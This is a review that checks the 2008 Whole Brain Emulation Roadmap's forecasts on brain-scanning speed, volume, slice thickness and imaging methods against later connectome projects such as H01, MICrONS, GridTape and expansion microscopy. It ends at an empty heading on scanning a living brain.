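# The 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap: How Its Projections Compare with Later Progress

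## Did scanning speed and scanned volume grow as projected?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into a computer. Scientists would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan, and run the model so that it reproduces the brain's internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out what this would require in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007 for experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom called the roadmap a first draft, to be corrected as better information came in, and better information about scanning is now available.

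The scan Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind destroys the brain. A technician preserves the tissue chemically, stains it with heavy metals, sets it in plastic and cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick, a step called sectioning. An electron microscope then photographs the slices. By following each cell from slice to slice, researchers can build a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. The thinnest axons and the spines on which many synapses sit are about 50 nanometres wide, so Sandberg and Bostrom asked for a resolution of about 5 nanometres in at least two directions. Their standard voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, measured 5×5×50 nanometres, with the slice thickness as the long side. A cubic millimetre of brain holds 800 trillion such voxels.

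### What the microscopes could do in 2008

In a block-face microscope, a knife or ion beam inside the instrument shaves a layer off the tissue block after each picture. The block takes only a light stain, so the electron beam has to stay longer on each point to get a clear signal. Sandberg and Bostrom put the speed at about 100,000 voxels a second, and the largest volume anyone had sectioned this way was below 0.01 mm³.

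A group at Harvard had built a prototype that separated cutting from imaging. Its lathe turned a block of tissue against a diamond knife and caught each slice on a moving plastic tape. Slices on tape can take more stain, which raised the imaging speed to about 1 million voxels a second. The largest volume the lathe had cut was 0.1 mm³, in 400 slices of 6.3 mm² each, at roughly 4 minutes a slice.

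Sandberg and Bostrom considered a block of 10 mm³, or 8×10¹⁵ voxels. A block-face microscope would need on the order of 2,000 years to image it, and a microscope reading slices from tape about 200. Both figures include only the time the beam spends on each pixel (10 microseconds and 1 microsecond, respectively). They leave out the time needed to move the sample, refocus and retake bad images, which turned out to matter a good deal.

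### The projection for a human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom looked to the chip industry for a faster microscope. Chipmakers wanted to draw circuit patterns with electrons because ultraviolet light could not draw them finely enough. One beam was too slow for a production line, so several groups were developing machines with hundreds or thousands of beams. These machines were essentially scanning electron microscopes, and converting them for imaging looked straightforward. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that a microscope with 1,000 beams, each still reading 1 million pixels a second, "appears reachable within the next ten years", which meant by 2018.

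From there they worked out "very tentatively" how long a human brain would take:

1. The brain, cut into 50-nanometre slices, contains 1.1×10²¹ voxels.
2. Only a tenth of it needs full resolution, because white-matter tracts, the interiors of cell bodies and similar regions can do with a coarser and faster scan. That leaves 1.1×10²⁰ voxels.
3. A thousand microscopes with 1,000 beams each, at 1 million voxels a second per beam, read 10¹² voxels a second.
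4. The division gives 1.1×10⁸ seconds, or about three and a half years. They wrote "less than 4 years".

Cutting was a separate job. They assigned it to 1,000 lathes, each working ten times faster than the Harvard prototype, for 3.5 years, and called this an enormous feat in itself. The arithmetic is correct. The prototype cuts a slice 6.3 mm² in area and 50 nanometres thick every 4 minutes, or about 0.11 mm³ a day, so 1,000 machines at ten times that rate would cut 1.4 litres of brain in about three and a half years.

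Two pages after this calculation, the roadmap gives a different voxel count for the same scan, 1.4×10²¹. At 5×5×50 nanometres per voxel, a brain of ordinary size, 1.4 litres, contains 1.12×10²¹ voxels, while the larger count would need a brain of 1.75 litres. The 1.4 may be the volume in litres, copied into the wrong place, but Sandberg and Bostrom showed no derivation for the larger count. With that count, the imaging would take 4.4 years instead of 3.5. The figures below use 1.1×10²¹.

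### Fewer beams, each much faster

Microscopes with many beams did arrive, and they came from the industry that Sandberg and Bostrom had named. Yin, Brittain and colleagues (2020), in *A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits*, traced the multi-beam instruments used in brain research to chip lithography, reverse engineering and wafer defect inspection. The number of beams stayed far below 1,000. ZEISS, the German optics company that makes what it calls the world's fastest scanning electron microscopes, offers up to 91.

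By 2015, a single beam could scan faster than the 2008 figure. The article *multiplebeam scanning electron microscopy* uses a single-beam rate of 20 million pixels a second. At that rate, scanning a cube of tissue 2 millimetres on a side with 10-nanometre voxels would take about 12 years, excluding overhead. A single beam's speed is limited because electrons packed closely together disturb one another and the detector can process only so many signals a second. *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* (Eberle, Mikula and colleagues, 2015) describes a microscope that avoids both limits by running several beams down one column and detecting their signals in parallel. It reports a speed gain of close to two orders of magnitude over a single beam.

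ZEISS gives a maximum speed of 1.22 billion pixels a second for mouse brain, exactly what 61 beams would deliver at 20 million each. The 2008 projection amounted to 1 billion pixels a second per machine, so it was about right on the total but wrong about how it would be reached. Whether the microscope met the 2018 deadline depends on which figure is used. ZEISS's figure is a manufacturer's peak from an undated page. In 2020, Yin and colleagues cited 0.45 billion from published work on mouse brain, a little under half of the projection.

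All of these are burst speeds, which count only the time when the microscope is taking pictures. Yin and colleagues noted that nobody had yet demonstrated what speeds multi-beam microscopes could sustain over a long run. They listed the stage's accuracy and settling time, changes of focus across a slice, stability over weeks of continuous work, and maintenance as possible limits. A ZEISS demonstration gives a rough idea of the loss. Its MultiSEM 706 recorded seven neighbouring fields of a mouse brain slice in less than 20 seconds. Assuming that each field covered about 10,000 square micrometres, as in an older 61-beam model, and that the pixels were 4 nanometres wide, the microscope recorded at least 0.2 billion pixels a second, including stage movements. The demonstration was far too short to show what speed the microscope could sustain over a job of many months.

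### Two campaigns of a cubic millimetre

Two projects have each scanned about 1 mm³ of mammalian brain this way. In 1979, Francis Crick gave the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue as an example of something it was no use asking for.

The human sample, H01, came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons had removed a piece of her temporal cortex to reach diseased tissue beneath it. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes how groups at Harvard and Google processed it. The Harvard team fixed the tissue quickly, stained it, and collected 5,019 slices, with a mean thickness of 33.9 nanometres, on tape. (Google's 2021 release post, *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex*, gave about 5,300 slices of 30 nanometres.) A 61-beam ZEISS microscope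 then imaged every slice with pixels of 4×4 nanometres. One slice of about 4.5 mm² filled more than 300 gigabytes, because neighbouring images have to overlap for the software to join them. The full set contained 225 million images.

Together these made 1.4 petabytes of data on 1.05 mm³ of cortex, in which the researchers found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The sample spans the cortex from its surface to the white matter, about 3 millimetres, but is only 0.17 millimetres thick, which Shapson-Coe and colleagues attributed to the method's limited throughput. At one byte per pixel, 1.4 petabytes would take about 13 days of exposure alone at ZEISS's peak speed, or about 36 days at 0.45 billion pixels a second.

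The mouse volume came from the MICrONS project, a collaboration between the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton University. The Baylor group first showed films to the living mouse and recorded the responses of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) reports that staff at the Allen Institute then cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, nominally 40 nanometres thick, in 12 days. The cutting machine ran automatically, but people watched it in shifts around the clock, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five transmission electron microscopes, which send electrons through a slice and record a whole field at a time with a camera, then imaged 26,652 of the slices in about six months.

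The scan produced 2 petabytes of data at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. The consortium then worked with the best stretch, 0.8 millimetres of consecutive slices with only about 0.1% missing. This block measured 1.3×0.87×0.82 millimetres in the living animal, slightly under 1 mm³. It contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, according to MICrONS Explorer's *cortical mm3* page. The block is in two parts because the team had to change the knife and trim the block again partway through cutting. Software later aligned the parts, and axons and dendrites can be followed across the join.

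| | H01, human temporal cortex | MICrONS, mouse visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | scanning, 61 beams | five transmission microscopes |
| Slices imaged | 5,019, mean 33.9 nm | 26,652, nominal 40 nm |
| Pixel size | 4×4 nm | about 4 nm |
| Volume | 1.05 mm³ | about 0.9 mm³ in the part reconstructed |
| Data | 1.4 petabytes | 2 petabytes |
| Cells | about 57,000 | more than 200,000 |
| Synapses | about 150 million | 523 million |

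This is ten times the 0.1 mm³ of 2008, and it took until about 2020. The 2008 figure, however, is the volume the Harvard lathe had cut, and photographing all of it at 1 million voxels a second would have taken two and a half years. Yin and colleagues put the largest mammalian dataset before theirs at about 0.07 mm³, so most of the growth in imaged volume since 2008 came in a single jump.

### From burst speed to calendar time

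MICrONS is the best case for measuring a microscope's output over months, since both the amount of data and the duration are known. Yin and colleagues reported that each microscope had a burst speed of 0.5 billion pixels a second, but a net speed of 0.1 billion after counting stage movement, image correction, quality checks and processing. A pipeline of six therefore had a net speed of 0.6 billion pixels a second.

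The average speed over the whole imaging period was lower still. Two petabytes is about 2×10¹⁵ pixels at one byte each, which matches the count implied by the area of the slices and the pixel size. Five microscopes took six months to image them, so each averaged only about 25 million pixels a second, a quarter of the net speed and a twentieth of the burst speed. At burst speed the five machines would have finished in 9 days, and at the quoted net speed in about 46. Part of the difference arose because the team began with 20-megapixel cameras and doubled its throughput when it moved to 50-megapixel ones. The rest was presumably due to downtime and to re-imaging slices that failed the quality check.

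A later design recovers some of the lost time. In *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* the microscope steers its electron beam across nine neighbouring fields before the stage has to move. This doubles the share of time that goes into taking pictures, to more than 30%, and brings the net average to 0.3 billion pixels a second over areas of a millimetre or so. It is the highest net speed for an electron microscope in the sources here discussed, and about a third of what Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for 2018. (Light microscopes that work on physically swollen tissue have a net speed of about 17 million voxels a second, according to *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, though with somewhat larger voxels.)

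The speed of a single machine rose about 1,200-fold between 2008 and the ZEISS peak, or 300-fold if the 2008 dwell time is compared with the best net speed. Net speed tripled between the MICrONS microscopes in 2020 and the beam-deflecting microscope in 2024. At that rate, it would reach a billion pixels a second around 2028, ten years later than projected, but this estimate deserves little weight because the trend rests on two data points.

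Cutting improved much less, at least in this campaign. The MICrONS team cut a slice every 37 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for the Harvard lathe, but the imaged part of each slice had less than a fifth of the area of a Harvard slice. Both machines therefore cut about 0.1 mm³ a day, though the true MICrONS figure is a little higher because the block was wider than the region the team imaged. MICrONS did show that a machine could keep up this pace for 12 days with constant human attendance, which was only a hope in 2008. The 2008 projection relied on a tenfold speedup, which this campaign did not achieve.

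### Larger volumes since 2025, and the whole mouse brain

The record volume has barely increased since these two campaigns. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still listed about 1 mm³ as the largest synapse-resolution volume for both mouse and human, which is 0.00007% of the human brain. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) described the same situation a few months later. Viren Jain leads Google's connectomics team and Jeff Lichtman runs the Harvard laboratory behind H01, so they would very likely know of any larger dataset.

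The notable results of 2025 and 2026 are complete maps of small nervous systems. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the map that Google, the Janelia Research Campus and partners had made of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. It covers every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of one animal, according to Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* page. Zanichelli and colleagues had already counted the map as complete a year before the announcement. The work took about four years and found more than 300 million connections, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, but other counts for the fly are much lower, about 50 million in Zanichelli and colleagues' table. The scanned volume is small, since a fly's brain measures 0.04 mm³, less than half of what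 the Harvard lathe had cut by 2008.

Some of the newest funding will spread existing imaging capacity to more users. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) is about Davi Bock, who wants to offer high-throughput imaging across biology. His laboratory took the 21 million images behind the fruit fly connectome.

The next step for mammals is scanning a whole mouse brain, which remains an ambition. Jain and Lichtman wrote that many laboratories are working to devise an approach, a task they called daunting, but they named no project that had begun scanning and gave no date. ZEISS says only, in *Volume EM with Multibeam Array Tomography*, that its method could be used for an entire mouse brain. The New Indian Express reported that the developers of the fly map intend their software to be used eventually for mice.

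On paper, scanning a whole mouse brain would be a large laboratory project but no longer an absurd one. A mouse brain measures 420 to 460 mm³, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and images with 10-nanometre voxels would fill about half an exabyte (500 petabytes). With the finer voxels of MICrONS, 4×4×40 nanometres, there would be about 7×10¹⁷ voxels. The five MICrONS microscopes would need about 170 years to image them at the pace they kept over six months. One beam-deflecting microscope would need a little over 70 years at its net speed, and twenty would need less than four. Cutting the brain into sections at the MICrONS pace would take one machine more than eleven years, or ten machines a little over one.

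Estimates on paper don't account for the joins between blocks of tissue. A mouse brain is too wide to slice as a single block of the kind MICrONS used, so it must first be divided, and each division destroys some tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that damage along the edges of blocks might become the main source of lost data, because long axons cross many edges and a tracer who loses an axon at one may pick up the wrong one on the far side. MICrONS crossed one seam, within a block that was cut in two runs, while a whole mouse brain would have many seams and a human brain far more.

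### Two claims without a firm date

At the end of their review of scanning, Sandberg and Bostrom expected the Harvard lathe, or a light microscope that photographs tissue as a knife shaves it, to yield a detailed connectome of the brain "in the very near future". Above all, they expected it to show the exact wiring of cortical minicolumns, the narrow vertical strands of neurons that run through the cortex.

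If "the brain" means a human brain or any mammal's, the claim failed, because nobody has scanned even 1% of a mouse brain at the necessary resolution in a single volume. The part about minicolumns has fared better. One of the studies published with the MICrONS dataset in 2025 gives a synapse-level wiring diagram of a cortical column, and the consortium's volume reaches through nearly all the layers of the cortex. But seventeen years is not the very near future, and proofreaders have corrected only some of the neurons in that volume so far. Sandberg and Bostrom's preceding statement was more accurate. They wrote that microscopes had apparently already reached the resolution needed to emulate a brain at the level of cell electrophysiology and connectivity, and that what remained was to manage the data and tissue and to scale up. Both cubic-millimetre campaigns used pixels of about 4 nanometres,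 close to the 5 they had asked for, and the difficulty since 2008 has been scaling up.

The other claim concerned the block of 10 mm³. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to test emulation on a small circuit, the one that makes cells in the primary visual cortex of a cat or monkey respond to edges of a particular orientation. Researchers would need to trace parts of more than a hundred neurons and thousands of synapses scattered through about 10 mm³, including the fibres that bring sensory signals from the thalamus. Imaging the whole block at full resolution would take 200 years, so they proposed imaging only part of it that way. The lathe would cut the block into a tape of slices in about three months, and the slices would be kept permanently. A researcher would scan them coarsely in a few days, find a target neuron, and then photograph at full resolution only the places where its branches ran,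 perhaps a thousandth of the volume. That would reduce the work to a few months and make the experiment "potentially feasible in the near-term".

Nobody has published a volume of 10 mm³ at this resolution, and the two major campaigns imaged everything instead of using the shortcut. MICrONS did go beyond the plan in recording from living tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that such recordings might accompany the tracing of a few dozen cells, and the consortium had them for about 75,000 neurons. It found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect with one another, across layers and visual areas. However, the animal was a mouse, and because the volume lies within the cortex, it cannot show where the fibres from the thalamus begin.

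Since then, faster microscopes have largely removed the need for a shortcut at this scale. A single beam-deflecting microscope at 0.3 billion pixels a second would image all 8×10¹⁵ voxels of the 10 mm³ block in about ten months, compared with the 2008 estimate of 200 years. Sandberg and Bostrom called the experiment only potentially feasible, so it is hard to call them wrong, but they were too hopeful about how soon someone would do it and underestimated how fast microscopes would become.

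### A human brain at the speeds measured so far

The table shows how long scanning a human brain would take at today's speeds, calculated as in 2008 by dividing the number of voxels by the scanning speed. It uses the 2008 figure of 1.1×10²¹ voxels, each 5×5×50 nanometres. The last column also uses the 2008 assumption that only a tenth of them need full resolution.

| Speed of one microscope (voxels a second) | One microscope, whole brain | 1,000 microscopes, whole brain | 1,000 microscopes, one tenth of the brain |
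|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (tape-collected slices, 2008) | 35 million years | 35,000 years | 3,500 years |
| 1 billion (2008 projection for 2018) | 35,000 years | 35 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.22 billion (ZEISS, rated peak) | 29,000 years | 29 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.3 billion (beam-deflecting microscope, net) | 116,000 years | 116 years | 12 years |
| 0.1 billion (MICrONS microscope, net) | 350,000 years | 350 years | 35 years |
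| 25 million (MICrONS microscope, average over six months) | 1.4 million years | 1,400 years | 140 years |

The 2008 projection looks slightly pessimistic compared with the rated peak speed. It was too optimistic by a factor of more than three compared with the best net speed, and by a factor of forty compared with the pace that MICrONS kept up for half a year. The MICrONS comparison is the harshest and perhaps unfair to newer machines, since the project began with slower cameras and was the first of its kind. The net speed of 0.3 billion is the more reasonable basis for a forecast made now, but it comes from areas of a few square millimetres, and no one has kept it up for years on a thousand machines.

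The table's inherited assumptions mostly make it too optimistic. Both large campaigns used smaller voxels than the Roadmap assumed. Every entry roughly doubles at the MICrONS voxel size and grows by a factor of 2.3 at that of H01. The saving from imaging only a tenth of the brain is untested at any scale. It worked in the plan for the visual cortex because that plan followed about a hundred chosen neurons, but an emulation needs every neuron, and the fine branches that need full resolution fill most of the grey matter. Without the saving, a thousand of the best microscopes would need more than a century. To finish the whole brain in four years at full resolution, each would have to sustain nearly 9 billion voxels a second, about 29 times the best net speed so far.

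Cutting has fallen further behind the projections than imaging has. At the pace of the MICrONS campaign, 1,000 machines would take 35 to 40 years to section a 1.4-litre brain. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed three and a half years because they expected each machine to become ten times faster. Without that speedup, meeting their schedule would take about 10,000 machines, each staffed day and night.

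## Did the roadmap back the right scanning methods?

Sandberg and Bostrom settled on destructive scanning after comparing eighteen imaging methods, from MRI to beams of helium atoms. They thought only electron microscopes could trace any chosen fibre through a dense block of tissue. They considered three ways of using them on a large scale: transmission microscopy of slices, imaging the face of a block, and scanning slices collected on tape. They favoured tape, had serious doubts about transmission microscopy, and found block-face imaging far too slow for large volumes.

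### How the three methods work

In a transmission electron microscope, the camera sits beneath the slice. A solid backing would stop the electrons before they reached the camera, so the slice has to lie across a hole. In 2008, technicians positioned the slices by hand. Each slice floated off the diamond knife onto a small trough of water, and a technician used an eyelash to steer it onto a metal grid about 3 millimetres across with a slot in the middle.

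A scanning electron microscope moves a narrow electron beam over the sample's surface, point by point, and collects the electrons that scatter back. It images only the surface, so the tissue can rest on something solid.

Block-face microscopes, which shave the block between pictures, are scanning microscopes too. Some use a knife, which removes 50 to 70 nanometres at a time. Others use a beam of gallium ions, which removes 30 to 50 nanometres from a face about 0.1 millimetres wide. Both methods avoid handling loose slices, but they destroy each layer after imaging it. *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* cites this loss as a reason why some laboratories will always want to keep their slices.

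The Harvard lathe pressed each slice onto moving tape while the knife was still cutting its far edge, so the slice was never loose. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this could be extremely reliable over large volumes. A footnote credits the text on ion-beam imaging to Kenneth Hayworth, whose papers on the lathe they also cite. At least part of the comparison therefore came from a developer of the method they favoured.

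### Transmission microscopy on slotted tape

Sandberg and Bostrom objected to transmission microscopy because its slices were hard to handle. Each slice sits on a grid as a film far less than a micrometre thick, with almost nothing beneath it. Nobody had automated the collection of slices, and they ruled out doing it by hand for a volume of 10 mm³. They thought transmission microscopes might in principle be orders of magnitude faster than scanning ones, because a camera captures all the pixels of a field at once. But the transmission microscopes of the time were only slightly faster, and multi-beam scanning microscopes were in development.

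Researchers automated the handling of the grids that hold brain slices in the microscope before they automated the collection of the slices. *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* describes how researchers cut a whole fruit fly brain into 7,062 slices about 40 nanometres thick. A robot took each grid from a cassette, corrected its angle if necessary, placed it in the microscope and put it back afterwards, but people still had to pick up the slices.

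*Reconstruction of motor control circuits in adult Drosophila* (Phelps, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2021) describes GridTape, a plastic tape that replaces the grids. A laser cuts a row of holes, each 2×1.5 millimetres, along the 8-millimetre-wide tape, and a film 50 nanometres thick covers them. The slicing machine matches the tape's speed to the rhythm of the knife, so that each slice lands over a hole and sticks there. The reel then goes into a vacuum housing attached to a standard transmission microscope. Motors wind the tape from slice to slice without an operator, and four cameras in a square record each field. The slicing machine collects more than 4,000 slices a day, over ten times as many as a person can, and a complete microscope costs about $300,000.

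Phelps and colleagues tried the method on the fly's ventral nerve cord, which is its equivalent of a spinal cord. They cut 4,355 slices, each about 45 nanometres thick, in 27 continuous hours, and one microscope imaged them in 60 days. They lost three slices to film damage, and in another six, poor placement hid at least a fifth of the nerve cord. None of these nine slices were adjacent, which matters because a tracer can often follow a fibre across one missing slice but may lose it across several. From the images, the team reconstructed all 507 motor neurons that control the fly's limbs.

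The largest mouse dataset, the MICrONS project's cubic millimetre, also came from the GridTape pipeline, according to the review *Morphomics via next-generation electron microscopy*. Smaller projects have also used GridTape. *Recurrent synapses between CO2-sensitive olfactory sensory neurons enable robust CO2 detection* used it to image 1,747 slices of a mosquito's brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested this solution, writing in a parenthesis that machines like the Harvard lathe might be modified to collect slices on tape with ready-made slots. But their projection for a human brain relied entirely on scanning microscopes. They were right that transmission microscopy could not scale up while people collected the slices, and right about what would change that, but they gave the method too little weight. Transmission microscopy produced the larger of the two cubic-millimetre datasets, measured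 by number of cells, and has reached the highest net speed so far.

The Roadmap's preferred method, which collects slices on solid tape and images them with a scanning electron microscope, has also done well. It was used for the human sample H01, although later laboratories mostly kept the tape and replaced the lathe with a more conventional cutting machine. Solid tape still has an advantage for large brains because it can hold bigger slices. Those of H01 covered about 4.5 mm², while a hole in the 2021 GridTape has an area of 3 mm². With smaller slices, a brain must be divided into more blocks, and axons must be traced across more seams.

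### Ion beams and small brains

Sandberg and Bostrom argued against block-face imaging mainly because they estimated that it would take 2,000 years to image a 10 mm³ block. They also objected that it destroys each layer, which rules out their shortcut of a coarse survey followed by close-ups. This second objection has mattered less than they expected, since neither cubic-millimetre campaign used the shortcut.

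A fly's brain is only 0.04 mm³. At the 2008 speed and voxel size, a single machine would need about ten years to scan it, and several machines or a modest gain in speed would cut that to a year or two. Jain and Lichtman note that fly researchers have used both block-face and transmission microscopy. The best-known ion-beam dataset is probably the "hemibrain", a map of much of one fly's central brain that the Janelia Research Campus published in 2020.

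The ion beam is slow, but it gives finer depth resolution because it can remove much thinner layers than a knife can reliably cut. The hemibrain's voxels measure 8 nanometres in every direction, so software can trace a fibre equally well whichever way it runs. The roadmap's 2008 judgement of the method still holds for a mammal's brain, and nobody has used an ion beam on anything close to a cubic millimetre.

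### Were slices of 50 nanometres thin enough?

The thinnest fibres in the brain are about 50 nanometres wide, so one that lies flat is no thicker than the slices Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. Unless it lines up exactly, it will straddle two slices and share both with whatever lies above or below it. This matters because, as Jain and Lichtman explain, tracing a fibre without ambiguity requires distinguishing it from its neighbours in depth as well as in the plane of the image.

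Thinner slices make it more likely that the fibre fills at least one whole slice. If we model the fibre as a flat layer 50 nanometres deep at a random height in the stack, the chance is (50 − *t*)/*t* for slices *t* nanometres thick, with *t* between 25 and 50. This chance rises from zero at 50 nanometres to 100% at 25. The table applies this formula to several datasets. The figures for young fly larvae come from *Comparative Connectomics Reveals How Partner Identity, Location, and Activity Specify Synaptic Connectivity*.

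| Dataset | Voxel (nm) | Voxels in 1 mm³ (trillions) | Chance that a flat 50 nm fibre fills a whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 assumption | 5×5×50 | 800 | 0% |
| Fly nerve cord, GridTape | 4.3×4.3×45 | 1,200 | 11% |
| Fly larvae, transmission | 3.8×3.8×40 | 1,730 | 25% |
| MICrONS, mouse | 4×4×40 | 1,560 | 25% |
| H01, human | 4×4×33.9 | 1,840 | 47% |
| Hemibrain, ion beam | 8×8×8 | 1,950 | 100% |

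This is a simplification, since fibres are round, slices vary in thickness and most fibres run at an angle. Thinner slices still clearly help, but they produce one and a half to two and a half times as much data for the same volume. *Connectomic Analysis of Brain Networks*, a review, describes a study by Kasthuri and colleagues that went thinner still, imaging 2,250 slices of mouse brain, each 29 nanometres thick.

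The assumed pixel size of 5 nanometres held up well, but the assumed slice thickness held up less well. That thickness was cautious even in 2008, when the Harvard lathe could already cut slices thinner than 40 nanometres and Sandberg and Bostrom's own list of methods gave 40 for slices on tape. They also mentioned tilting a slice under the beam to recover detail within its thickness, but the large scanning projects cut thinner slices instead.

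### Swelling the tissue instead of sharpening the microscope

Light microscopes had only a supporting role in 2008. Light cannot separate details much closer together than about 0.2 micrometres, four times the width of a thin axon. Sandberg and Bostrom described several ways round this diffraction limit. Patterned illumination could resolve 50 nanometres, but the strong light damaged the sample. An optical fibre held close to the surface could do better, at the expense of speed. They expected light microscopy to be useful mostly for testing software and data handling, and for identifying chemicals. (Their hope that a light microscope with a built-in knife might soon deliver a detailed connectome does not fit with this, since its voxels measured 0.3×0.5 micrometres, far too coarse by their own standard.)

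All these methods changed the microscope. Expansion microscopy, which researchers introduced in 2015, changes the tissue. A gel that swells in water pulls the contents of the cells apart until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish them. The most relevant demonstration for connectomics is *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, published in *Nature* in May 2025 by a group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google. The group calls its method LICONN. It works as follows:

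1. A fixative containing acrylamide, a gel ingredient, flows through the blood vessels of an anaesthetised mouse. The group then cuts the brain into slices 50 micrometres thick.
2. A gel forms throughout each slice, with the cells' proteins anchored to it. Heat and detergent loosen the tissue so that it can stretch.
3. In water the gel swells about fourfold. At this stage the group can add antibodies, which attach to chosen proteins and carry a fluorescent label.
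4. A second gel, which does not swell, holds the first one open. A third gel then swells the whole sample about fourfold again.
5. A dye that binds to proteins in general makes the cells visible.

Total expansion averaged 15.4-fold. The microscope resolves about 280 nanometres across and 730 in depth, which corresponds to roughly 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue. The main sample was a piece of mouse cortex just under a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in volume. A single microscope imaged it in 6.5 hours at a net 17 million voxels a second, with voxels of 9.7×9.7×25.9 nanometres.

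The group checked the tracing in mice in which a few neurons produce a fluorescent protein that showed the true course of their axons. Two people who could not see the fluorescence traced 37 stretches of axon, 0.88 millimetres in all, and followed a wrong path once. The group tested its software on another volume, about 84,000 cubic micrometres of the hippocampus. The software reproduced 92.8% of the links in neurons that people had traced by hand, and it never fused two axons or dendrites. Manual correction raised the figure to 95.6%. Automatic detection of excitatory synapses had an F1 score of 0.90 to 0.92, where 1 means no missed or false detections. The group considers the automated accuracy comparable to the best results from electron microscopy.

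This is strong evidence that light microscopy can be used to trace neurons, though only over a very small volume. It also suggests that 5-nanometre pixels are finer than tracing requires, since LICONN's were almost twice as wide. The difference in speed between light and electron microscopy is smaller than the voxel rates suggest, because each LICONN voxel covers more tissue. At this pace, one LICONN microscope would need a little over nine months to image a cubic millimetre, while the beam-deflecting transmission electron microscope would need about two months at its net speed with the MICrONS voxel size.

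Depth is harder to extend than width. The main sample was only 22 micrometres deep, and the objective lens can focus no more than 0.6 millimetres into the gel, or about 40 micrometres of original tissue. To go deeper, the group imaged the top layer of a gel, sliced most of it off and imaged the next layer, overlapping the two images so that no fibre was lost at the cut. After twelve rounds the volume was 205 micrometres deep. Electron microscopists who cut a plastic block have no such overlap. It is not yet known whether the gel swells evenly enough across a piece several millimetres wide. The group expects it to, but has only tried slices up to 300 micrometres thick.

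Other laboratories have given up resolution for speed. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a light microscope called ExA-SPIM that imaged whole mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour. At fourfold expansion, its resolution is about 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth. That is enough to follow a few labelled neurons over long distances but too coarse to trace densely packed unlabelled ones. A new lens and greater expansion should improve this to between 50 and 150 nanometres across.

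### Adding the chemistry

Electron microscopes show the shape of cells but very little of their chemistry. Expansion also offers a way to see both. Sandberg and Bostrom's candidate was array tomography, which they called "a new method with great promise". Researchers cut the tissue into slices 50 to 200 nanometres thick, mount them on glass, treat them with fluorescent antibodies and photograph them with a light microscope. They then wash the antibodies out, apply different ones and repeat. Finally they stain the same slices with metal and image them with a scanning electron microscope.

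Combining fluorescent and electron images was sound in principle, but the large scanning campaigns did not adopt it. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most connectomes still lack detailed molecular information. Combining the images is laborious, and in array tomography the fluorescent image has a resolution of about 200 nanometres, much coarser than the electron image.

In swollen tissue, one microscope can record both the structure and the labels at nearly the same resolution. The LICONN group used antibodies to distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and to find electrical junctions between astrocytes, a type of supporting cell. Electron microscope images usually don't show these junctions, because detecting them takes especially high resolution. The group also trained software to predict the positions of two synaptic proteins from the general protein stain alone, which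 frees a colour channel for something else.

Expansion microscopy also allows the repeated staining that made array tomography attractive. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Kang and colleagues used successive rounds of antibodies to show more than 20 proteins in one piece of expanded mouse brain, and aligned the rounds to within 25 to 39 nanometres. The same approach can attach protein barcodes to neurons to help trace them. Sandberg and Bostrom were therefore right that shape and chemistry would have to come from the same tissue, but they missed expansion microscopy, which now looks most likely to provide both.

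### X-rays

X-rays pass through thicker tissue than electrons do, so X-ray imaging needs fewer slices, or none. But in 2008 the images were too coarse. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a scan of a fly larva's brain with a resolution of about 1 micrometre, which showed individual neurons but no synapses. Soft X-rays, which have longer wavelengths, could resolve 30 nanometres, but only in samples up to 10 micrometres thick. The radiation needed for 50-nanometre images also exceeded the dose that kills yeast cells.

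Zanichelli and colleagues describe two advances since then. In 2020, Kuan and colleagues achieved a resolution below 100 nanometres across a piece of tissue measuring 300×200×1,000 micrometres, or 0.06 mm³. In 2023, Bosch and colleagues got below 40 nanometres and could see individual synapses. They kept the sample extremely cold and embedded it in a resin that withstands radiation. Sandberg and Bostrom had pointed to the cooling but not the resin, noting that tissue frozen into a glassy state tolerates a thousand times the radiation dose.

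Researchers have also imaged a whole brain with X-rays, though only finely enough to show cells. Nobody has yet used X-rays to image a large volume at synaptic resolution, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the technique emerging. Jain and Lichtman describe another method as only potentially promising. In it, X-rays strike brain tissue stained with the heavy metal osmium, and a microscope forms an image from the electrons the tissue emits.

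### Scanning a living brain

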